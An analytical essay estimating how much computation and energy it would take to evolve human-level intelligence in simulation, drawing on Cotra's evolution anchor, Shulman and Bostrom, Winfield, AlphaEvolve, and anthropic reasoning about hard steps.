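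Their estimates use two units that are easy to confuse. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication that a computer performs on decimal numbers, and the total work in a computation is counted in FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 seconds performs 10^17 FLOP.

### A billion years in one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined the argument that if natural selection produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, then evolution run on computers should produce it too, once they are fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors went through. They asked how fast the computers would have to be.

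Shulman and Bostrom left out most of the history of life and started with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to repeat the evolution of the molecules that supply cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom also counted neurons rather than animals, because testing each individual usually takes most of the computation in artificial evolution, and testing an animal's intelligence means simulating its brain.

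There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. People add almost nothing to this, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

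The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that figure by another 1,000 to 10,000. Treating whole groups of neurons as units can cut the simple model's computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

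Shulman and Bostrom wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than nature:

rate = number of neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
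| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments, costliest case | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from the estimate's inputs, but the lower one is 1,000 times too small. It would be correct only if simulating a neuron took 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation about every 17 minutes.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of progress in computing would not close the gap, and the slip makes this conclusion look weaker than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace would raise 10^16 to about 10^31, which just reaches the lower end of their printed range but falls short of the corrected figure by a factor of 1,000.

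### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated a total rather than a rate. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system, and she used the work done by all animal brains since the first neurons as one of several points of comparison. Her calculation has three steps:

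1. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. A well-studied species has some 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s.
3. Over the whole period this comes to 10^16 × 10^25 = 10^41 FLOP.

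She used worms because she thought the average ancestor over this period was tiny. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms, but the human population has been that large only very recently.

Both estimates include the number 10^25, but it is a number of neurons for Shulman and Bostrom and a rate of computation for Cotra. Only the totals are comparable, and Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is close to the 3 × 10^41 in the first row of the table.

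This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures assume that a neuron does very little computation. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating the neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per worm and raise the total to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. Nobody knows how much of that detail matters to an animal's intelligence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of Cotra's figure and the objections to it, reports estimates for the human brain ranging from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

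Cotra doubted that evolution was the best comparison, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on the others. She thought engineers could probably use less computation than evolution did. But she left the figure at 10^41 partly because she might have missed something, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA in early animals with hardly any neurons. She gave about a 10 per cent chance that even her estimate based on evolution was too low.

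### The distance from present computers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals perform that much computation every 50 seconds. Her total is larger by a factor of

10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14,

or 200 trillion.

If recent growth continued, even this gap would close within a few decades. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Fivefold growth adds about 0.7 to the exponent of ten each year, and the exponent has to rise by 14.3, so closing the gap would take about 20 years. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 each year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 36 years.

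A larger training run has probably already taken place. *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (PC Gamer, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the training of GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The article gives no figure in FLOP, but if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days, the run used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from that figure would make the date about four months earlier at fivefold growth.

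Whether such growth can last matters much more. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and runs cannot get longer forever. Energy is a harder limit. One of the largest AI data centres has the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so each operation uses roughly 1.6 × 10^−12 joules. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP would take 1.6 × 10^11 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). Humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010, so this is about 300 million years of energy use at the 2010 rate.

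Physics limits how much more efficient chips can become. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Ege Erdil that one FLOP involves 100 to 1,000 such erasures. Even with 100 erasures per FLOP and perfect efficiency, Cotra's total would take about 30,000 exajoules, more than 50 times the energy humanity used in 2010. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's limit. Without it, the 20-year and 36-year projections would require a vast expansion of the energy supply as well as better chips.

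### The energy that evolution used

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, wanted to challenge the expectation that artificial evolution would soon produce superhuman machines. He therefore began *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* by asking how much energy natural evolution took to produce people.

For an upper limit, he added up all the solar energy that living things have captured. Photosynthesis stores about 3,000 exajoules a year, roughly half of it at sea. Since plants colonised the land around 390 million years ago, it has stored about 1.2 × 10^12 exajoules. Over the previous three billion years, photosynthesis at sea stored about 4.5 × 10^12 exajoules, which brings the total to 5.7 × 10^12. Much of that energy did not contribute to human evolution, and some of it is still in the ground as oil and gas.

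For a lower limit, Winfield counted only our own ancestors. He divided their history into seven stages, from single cells to hominids. For each stage he estimated how much energy an individual used before it reproduced, how many generations there were, and how many individuals lived at once. For hominids the sum is:

- energy used by each individual: 4.65 × 10^10 joules over 15 years;
- generations: 400,000;
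- population: 1,000.

Multiplying these gives 1.9 × 10^19 joules, or about 19 exajoules, but Winfield's table gives 186. The figures for every other stage are also ten times too high, so his inputs add up to about 800 exajoules, not the 8,000 he states. The error hardly matters compared with an upper limit of 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. Correcting it changes the ratio between the upper and lower limits from 700 million to 7 billion.

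Most of this range comes from the choice of which creatures to count, which also affects Cotra's total. If only the brains of Winfield's 1,000 hominids are counted, each at 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's figure for a modern person, they would perform about 2 × 10^32 FLOP over six million years. The earlier stages lasted longer and had larger populations, but their brains were so much smaller that they would probably add less than this. The resulting total is hundreds of millions of times smaller than 10^41. At fivefold growth, training runs would reach that total in about eight years.

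But our ancestors could not have evolved alone, because eating other species, escaping from them and catching their diseases affected which individuals survived. Winfield left plants and insects out of his lower limit, although people depend on both for food. He concluded that nobody can know how much of the Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve, because species' histories are too entangled to separate. Any estimate therefore has to cover nearly the whole range.

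### From a small robot to a human brain

Winfield also worked out what artificial evolution costs. If E is the total energy, g the number of generations, p the number of individuals in each generation, and e the energy needed to simulate and test one individual, then

E = g × p × e.

His example was a robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons, as complex as evolved controllers had become. Evolving one might take 1,000 generations of 100 individuals. A desktop computer could do this in 10 hours, using 9,000 kilojoules. This energy covers 100,000 tests, so e is 90 joules.

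A human brain has at least 10^14 connections between its neurons, and a nematode has about 5,000. Winfield treated his robot as comparable to a nematode, and suggested that testing a creature with a brain like ours might therefore take 10^10 to 10^12 times more energy. This would raise e to between 9 × 10^11 and 9 × 10^13 joules.

The lower figure is plausible for today's machines. At the energy efficiency of the data centre described above, 9 × 10^11 joules would power a simulated brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 18 years, roughly the length of a childhood.

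With g and p unchanged, the total is surprisingly small. It comes to between 0.09 and 9 exajoules, which humanity used in somewhere between an hour and a half and six days in 2010. But this assumes that 1,000 generations of 100 individuals could produce a human-level mind, and there is no reason to think so. The result changes greatly with the populations and generations that Winfield assumed for natural evolution:

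| Generations (g) | Individuals (p) | E with the lower e | E with the higher e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as for the robot | 100 | 0.09 EJ | 9 EJ |
| 400,000, as for hominids | 1,000 | 360 EJ | 36,000 EJ |
| 750 million, as for early mammals | 10,000 | 7 million EJ | 700 million EJ |

The last row is too high for a history of mammals because it assumes every individual had a human-sized brain. Even so, the table shows that the formula can support almost any conclusion, because nobody knows g and p. The values from nature reflect how many generations evolution took, which may be far more than necessary, and the robot's values come from a much easier task.

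Winfield thought e was also likely to be higher than his scaling suggested, because complex creatures take longer to test. He cited an experiment by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard, who evolved the bodies of simple virtual creatures along with their controllers. The creatures only had to move efficiently across a ridged, icy landscape, but the work took 100 years of processor time, nearly 90,000 times as long as evolving the robot controller had taken. He also expected that evolving complex minds would require ecosystems of species that evolve together, so p would have to include the prey, predators and rivals as well.

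### The cost of a world to live in

Sempere objects, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, that Cotra counted only the computation inside brains. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation also has to compute the animal's surroundings. Similarly, a computer running AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as run the program's neural network.

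Nuño Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. His suggestions ranged from the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt turned these suggestions into totals. Running Minecraft's hardware for the whole of animal evolution would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware of a particular atmospheric simulation would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the brains. However, these totals assume a single machine for the whole planet. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains.

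A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, suggested an intermediate amount of computation for the environment. If the brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, the simulation could use another 4 × 10^24 for the environment without changing the total much. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot of 10 metres by 10 would get almost 10^12 FLOP/s, similar to a good graphics card. The reader thought this was probably enough for a very detailed simulation, especially if empty places used less computation.

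Sempere replied that animals, water and air would move between plots, making it difficult to keep all the plots consistent. The plan also assumes that worms can share the computation used to simulate their surroundings. If the same amount of computation were divided equally among them, each worm would have only about 4,000 FLOP/s for simulating everything it touches.

Cotra had noted in her report that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, and that better players will need larger networks. She therefore expected the players to use most of the computation. Another reader replied that this is more plausible for text or a simple Atari game than for a world in which intelligence could evolve.

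The Harvard team's simulated ecologies also give some reason for doubt, because they suggest that for small creatures in a shared world, brain arithmetic can be a tiny part of the computing time. In the largest worlds, about 60,000 agents had networks of up to 25,000 weights. At two operations per weight, running all those networks for 2 million steps takes around 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 could theoretically perform in six seconds. The runs took at least 10 hours, probably because the rest of the time went on moving data around the chip and simulating water, food and the agents' bodies.

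Repeating evolution would be impossible if the simulation had to follow every molecule in the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt discuss an estimate of 10^60 FLOP, from a blogger who assumed one operation per second for each atom in 10^10 people and multiplied by a million to cover everything else. They rightly call the million arbitrary and think one operation per atom is far too few. But it's hard to see why evolving intelligence would require a copy of every molecule. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a close imitation of nature.

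Erdil tried to avoid these choices by treating the whole Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. He divided the energy it receives by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, made large deductions for inefficiency and waste, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation using the energy efficiency of the human body and got an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's total. These results depend heavily on how much sunlight one assumes went into computation. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can also take more energy than the process itself. The energy the Earth receives is therefore not an upper limit on the energy needed to simulate it.

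They had also tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours because it was hard to decide how much detail, space and time to include. A smaller world has fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations. They also thought Cotra's estimate was attractive because it rests on something that actually happened, while an estimate for an invented world would rest on a guess about what might have been enough for intelligence to evolve.

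I think 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate if simulating a world shared by many creatures takes little compute, but not a safe upper limit.

### Time and work

The slowness of natural evolution is not the main obstacle, because simulated animals do not have to grow up at the speed of real ones. The early mammals in Winfield's example took about ten weeks to produce a generation, while his desktop computer got through a generation of robots in 36 seconds.

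According to Epoch AI's latest figure, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It would need about two trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. Two trillion such data centres could in principle finish in a year, but they would perform the same number of operations and use the same amount of energy.

Adding computers also can't shorten the run indefinitely. They can test the members of one generation at the same time, but they can't start the next generation until they have simulated its parents. If a simulation updates its neurons every millisecond, a billion years contains about 3 × 10^19 updates. A chip with two billion clock cycles a second would take 500 years to complete them, even if each update needed only one cycle. A simulation of this kind therefore couldn't finish in Shulman and Bostrom's one year on present chips,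 however many were used. Still, 500 years is very little compared with two trillion, so the total amount of computation remains by far the larger problem.

### Minds simpler than ours

All three estimates concern human-level intelligence, or AI that could transform the world. Having a goal may require much less computation. Agents that remember what a container holds evolved in a few thousand generations. The Harvard team's largest runs took one H100 about 14 hours, which is at most 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2 × 10^21 times less than Cotra's total.

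Animals such as fish, which clearly seek food and avoid danger, fall between those agents and people. Cotra's method is little help in estimating what it would take to evolve one. Winfield allows about 100 million years between the first multi-celled animals and the first vertebrates in the sea, a sixth of the time since the first neurons. At a constant 10^25 FLOP/s, reaching the first fish would take about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, only six times less than reaching people. This figure is just the number of worms multiplied by their computing rate and the time that passed, so it would be the same if no fish had ever evolved.

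## Whether shortcuts or luck change the estimate

Evolving a mind on a computer might take far less than Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, because researchers would not have to repeat everything natural selection did. It might take far more if intelligence evolved on Earth only through unusual luck.

### Inefficiencies of natural selection

Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection was not aiming at intelligence. It favoured cleverer animals only where being clever helped them leave offspring, and often it did not. A better brain can use more energy or take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, there is little time for learning to pay off. They list other inefficiencies too:

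- Much of selection's work went into traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Populations get stuck. If every small change to a design makes it worse, selection cannot reach a better design that requires several changes at once.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring.
- Different mutations often have similar effects, but natural selection makes no use of this.

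An engineer could avoid many of these problems, for example by giving the creatures a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. A short test might also take much less computation than simulating a creature's brain for its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that such improvements would probably save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but for all they knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36 FLOP. At the efficiency of today's chips, that would still take about 3,000 times the energy humanity used in 2010. Saving 10 would reduce the total to 10^31 FLOP, which would take about as much energy as humanity used in 11 days of 2010.

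Saving 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 chip performs in ten seconds. This is hard to believe, since the Harvard team's simple foragers took up to 5,000 times as much computation. The same saving is easier to believe if the starting estimate is the 4 × 10^51 FLOP needed to simulate every neuron in great detail, because it would leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4.

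Removing some of evolution's inefficiencies would save less computation than it seems. Suppose nine out of ten embryos die of mutations that a computer could have ruled out. Skipping those embryos would not lower Cotra's total if they die before they have brains, because they add nothing to it. To cut the total by ten orders of magnitude, researchers would need a search that succeeds with far fewer generations or far smaller populations.

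### A language model that proposes the mutations

One way to improve the search is to replace random mutations with informed guesses. Google DeepMind does this in AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any program and gives it a score.
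2. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs that did well and their scores.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. The system makes the change, and the evaluation function scores the result.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents in turn.

Apart from the language model, this is an ordinary evolutionary loop.

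The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. A method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program for finding such methods and evolved a better one. It scored each version partly on how few multiplications its best method needed. After 15 mutations, the evolved program found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a later version that takes 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, and works in any number system that allows division by two.

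AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from its language model, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions. This roughly thousandfold reduction does not show how much either system saves over random mutation, because FunSearch also used a language model.

Selection still contributes a great deal beyond the language model's own proposals. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of their system without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. It did worse on both problems they tried.

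### What the shortcuts cost

According to the report on AlphaEvolve, a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The goals of Watson's foragers seem second-hand for the same reason, since a person decided what counted as success. Later uses divide the work in the same way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), where the aim is to speed up calculations on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator. *AgentDiscover* (2026) goes further than AlphaEvolve by letting an AI agent run the search itself, but a separate program still scores the results.

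The language model also brings back the problem of imitation. Novikov and colleagues say that it uses its "world knowledge" to mutate programs. Unlike random mutations, these mutations draw on knowledge that came largely from things people wrote.

Not every shortcut has these costs:

| Shortcut | What people contribute |
|---|---|
| Keeping a record of lethal mutations | Nothing that affects what the creatures pursue |
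| Leaving out parasites | A choice of which dangers the creatures face |
| Scoring creatures on reasoning tests | The standard of success |
| Letting a language model propose changes | Ideas from human writing |

Suppose a researcher uses a system like AlphaEvolve to evolve foragers. The system's language model has learned from many descriptions of hungry animals, so it adds a variable called "hunger". The variable rises until the forager eats, and higher values make the forager search harder. The model also adds a rule that makes the forager whimper when the variable is high. Foragers with these additions find more food, so the system keeps them.

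On a teleosemantic view, the hunger variable may now have the function of getting the forager to eat, even though a language model suggested it. The whimper only came along with the useful variable, as the heart's thump comes along with its pumping. The forager whimpers because hungry creatures do so in the texts the model learned from, so the whimper is poor evidence that it feels or wants anything. The shortcut need not prevent the forager from having goals of its own, but it makes them harder to recognise because human examples helped shape the forager.

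A researcher could avoid one of these problems but not the other. If a language model proposed mutations for agents in a world like the Harvard team's, nobody would have to write a score, but the agents could still inherit human ideas. If the researcher instead scored random mutations on reasoning tests, there would be no human ideas to copy, but a person would have set the standard of success. On the view that a state's content depends only on how a system is organised now, neither problem affects whether the result has thoughts.

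### Counting only the planets that succeeded

When the animats evolved to catch small blocks, 13 of 50 populations reached a perfect score. The researchers could see the 37 failures, so they knew success was fairly common but not guaranteed. Evolution on Earth is a single run, and we could not have observed it if it had failed to produce intelligence.

This is an observation selection effect. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, explain it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in animals on our planet. We do, so it probably isn't. The same reasoning does not work for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens. *Observer selection effects* notes that every intelligent species would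 find a run of lucky coincidences in its own past.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have animals with simple nervous systems. On an easy theory, 500 of these planets go on to produce a civilisation. On a hard theory, only one does. Whichever theory is true, scientists in a civilisation can add up the computation done by brains on their own planet and get 10^41 FLOP. The number of attempts they should expect to need is very different:

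- If the easy theory is true, researchers who simulate one planet after another until they succeed will need two on average, or 2 × 10^41 FLOP.
- If the hard theory is true, they will need 1,000 on average, or 10^44 FLOP, assuming that a failed run costs as much as a successful one.

Even 1,000 attempts might not be enough. If each attempt has a probability ε of succeeding, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

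1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use this formula to discuss life elsewhere in the universe. On the hard theory, 1,000 simulated planets have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one civilisation, and 3,000 have a 95 per cent chance. On the easy theory, five planets have a 97 per cent chance.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case than one in 1,000, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. People on that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded.

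### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that we exist favours the easy theory. Two assumptions give different answers:

- **The self-sampling assumption.** You should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some kind that actually exist. The observers you could have been are called the reference class.
- **The self-indication assumption.** You should treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers.

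Suppose you start by giving the easy and hard theories a 50 per cent chance each. If you apply self-sampling, with members of civilisations as the reference class, your existence favours neither theory, because on both theories every member of a civilisation lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. You should therefore still give each theory 50 per cent.

Under the self-indication assumption, the easy theory becomes more probable because it predicts 500 times as many civilisations. If the civilisations are all about the same size, its probability rises to 500/501, or 99.8 per cent.

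Shulman illustrates self-indication with a radio show that tosses a coin. The show calls one random phone number if the coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. An opponent can reply that you had a phone before the toss and might not have been called, whereas nobody was waiting to be born on one of the planets.

Self-indication can also outweigh almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything we know about biology favors a hard theory, on which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, over an easy one by a factor of a trillion trillion. Someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. It seems wrong to settle a biological question with so little regard for biological evidence.

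Self-indication favours a universe crowded with civilisations, but astronomers have not seen any. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as an apparent contradiction. There is no contradiction if civilisations are common but rarely spread or make themselves visible, and Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication tends to favour explanations of this kind.

A different problem with self-sampling is that its answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice doesn't affect the important conclusions if the class is large enough. Their method uses all of a person's evidence, including all her memories, and combines two probabilities: that someone with exactly those memories exists, and that a random choice among the observers would pick her. In the 1,000-planet example, having 500 times as many observers makes it about 500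 times as likely that such a person exists, but 1/500 as likely that a random choice would pick her. These effects cancel, so the method gives the same result as self-sampling here and leaves the two theories equally probable.

### Octopuses and crows

If our existence alone does not settle the matter, other facts about evolution might. The most useful facts are about animals that are not our ancestors, because we would be here whether or not those animals had become intelligent.

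The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors did so about 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

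Clever animals outside our own ancestry, such as crows, help us estimate how much luck evolution needed. Suppose you think it equally likely that clever animals outside the dominant species' ancestry appear on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding them on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as probable as the first. So evolution probably did not need much luck to get from simple nervous systems to the abilities of a crow.

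This evidence does not rule out luck altogether. Shulman and Bostrom suggest several places where it could still be hidden:

- In the common ancestor. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited nervous systems from it, and perhaps some unnoticed feature that made large brains possible. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.
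- In the kind of brain. An octopus's intelligence may depend on mechanisms that could never develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program cannot become a scientist by getting better at chess.
- Between clever animals and people. Human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that this last fact means much. They note that other species share nearly all the individual abilities that seem necessary for human technology, including tool use, abstraction and teaching across generations. Other hominins may also have evolved human-like intelligence before people drove them to extinction. If the first species to develop technology usually prevents others from doing so, intelligent observers will normally find themselves alone, even if their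 kind of intelligence evolves easily.

### What the timing shows

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably be habitable for only about another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used a similar comparison to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. There is also no obvious reason for the time it normally takes to match the Sun's lifetime. Carter concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, so most planets never produce it, and those that do must produce it unusually quickly.

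Carter thought that a few hard steps caused the delay. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one unlikely to happen in the time available. When all the hard steps do happen, we can infer little from their timing about how hard each one was.

The economist Robin Hanson explains this with an example about picking locks. In a simplified version, a person has one hour to open two locks by trial and error. One lock takes 10 hours on average and the other takes 10,000. Only about one person in 200,000 opens both in time. But among those who succeed, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, with about 20 minutes left over. Someone who heard only about the successes could not tell which lock was harder.

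The habitable time left after humans appeared gives a clue to the number of hard steps. In the usual model, the last of n hard steps happens, on average, after a fraction n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. If humans appeared 80 per cent of the way through, the best fit is four steps. The probability of completing every step by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With seven hard steps, only about 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets that complete them all would do so as early as ours did, so a number much higher than seven is unlikely.

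In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025) argues that some steps take effect slowly. For example, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. After allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays, he gets a best fit of two or three steps. He counts the appearance of humans as one, because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. His best candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells.

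Those two steps came long before the first neurons, so a simulation that starts with neurons would not need to repeat them. They therefore add nothing to the expected number of attempts, however unlikely they were. The estimate would still include the appearance of humans, and we cannot tell how unlikely that step was from when it happened.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a hard step need not have occurred in that period. *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part that appeared through luck. If the hard part appeared long before humans, selection could have been improving the easy part since then.

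Mills and colleagues reject the assumption behind Carter's argument. They think that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them, and that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that apparently unique events, such as the origin of complex cells, may also have happened in other lineages that left no trace, or that the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available space. They present this as a testable alternative, not a refutation. If they are right, a simulated planet with suitable conditions might not need much luck.

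### How far luck changes the total

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that observation selection effects do not defeat the argument that evolution shows human-level AI is feasible. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument. The self-sampling assumption gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support, since convergent evolution and evolutionary timing rule out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. They were more doubtful that anyone could simulate the necessary evolution on a computer, because this might require reducing the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

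In their review of Cotra's later estimate of 10^41 FLOP, Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil's objections based on luck could raise it by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP. The upper figure treats Earth as one success among a million attempts. They also list the inefficiency of evolution as a reason to lower the estimate, but give no number for it.

Six orders of magnitude is a large correction, but under the self-sampling assumption the true correction could be much larger, because the timing evidence limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. The correction could also be close to zero, as Mills and colleagues' account would suggest.

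There may also be a cheaper way to make up for bad luck than starting again a million times. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. Ten times as long makes success 10 times as likely if there is one hard step, but 1,000 times as likely if there are three. This is because a longer run keeps the steps it has already completed, while a new run has to begin again. A real planet eventually becomes uninhabitable, but a simulated sun need never grow too hot. If one run has a one-in-a-million chance, the approximate cost of a good chance of success is:

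| Hard steps after the first neurons | Separate runs | One longer run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^47 FLOP | 10^47 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^47 FLOP | 10^44 FLOP |
| 3 | 10^47 FLOP | 10^43 FLOP |

The longer run would have to last 100 times as long even with three hard steps. If a billion simulated years took 500 years on present chips, as the earlier calculation suggested, the longer run would take 50,000 years. A larger world might achieve the same result sooner, if doubling the number of animals doubled the chance of each step. But if human-level intelligence involved only one hard step after the first neurons, as Watson's account suggests, neither method would save anything.

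Savings and luck could easily offset each other. If better methods saved ten orders of magnitude and accounting for luck added six, the total would be 10^37 FLOP. At today's efficiency, that would take about as much energy as humanity would use in 30,000 years at the 2010 rate. Nobody knows either number well enough to say whether the estimate of 10^41 FLOP is too high or too low.

These corrections apply to human-level intelligence. Our existence does not depend on octopuses evolving the ability to hunt, remember and use tools, so their abilities are better evidence than ours of what evolution can easily produce. For a machine with goals like an octopus's, the luck we might overlook is mainly in the evolution of the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses, including its simple nervous system.
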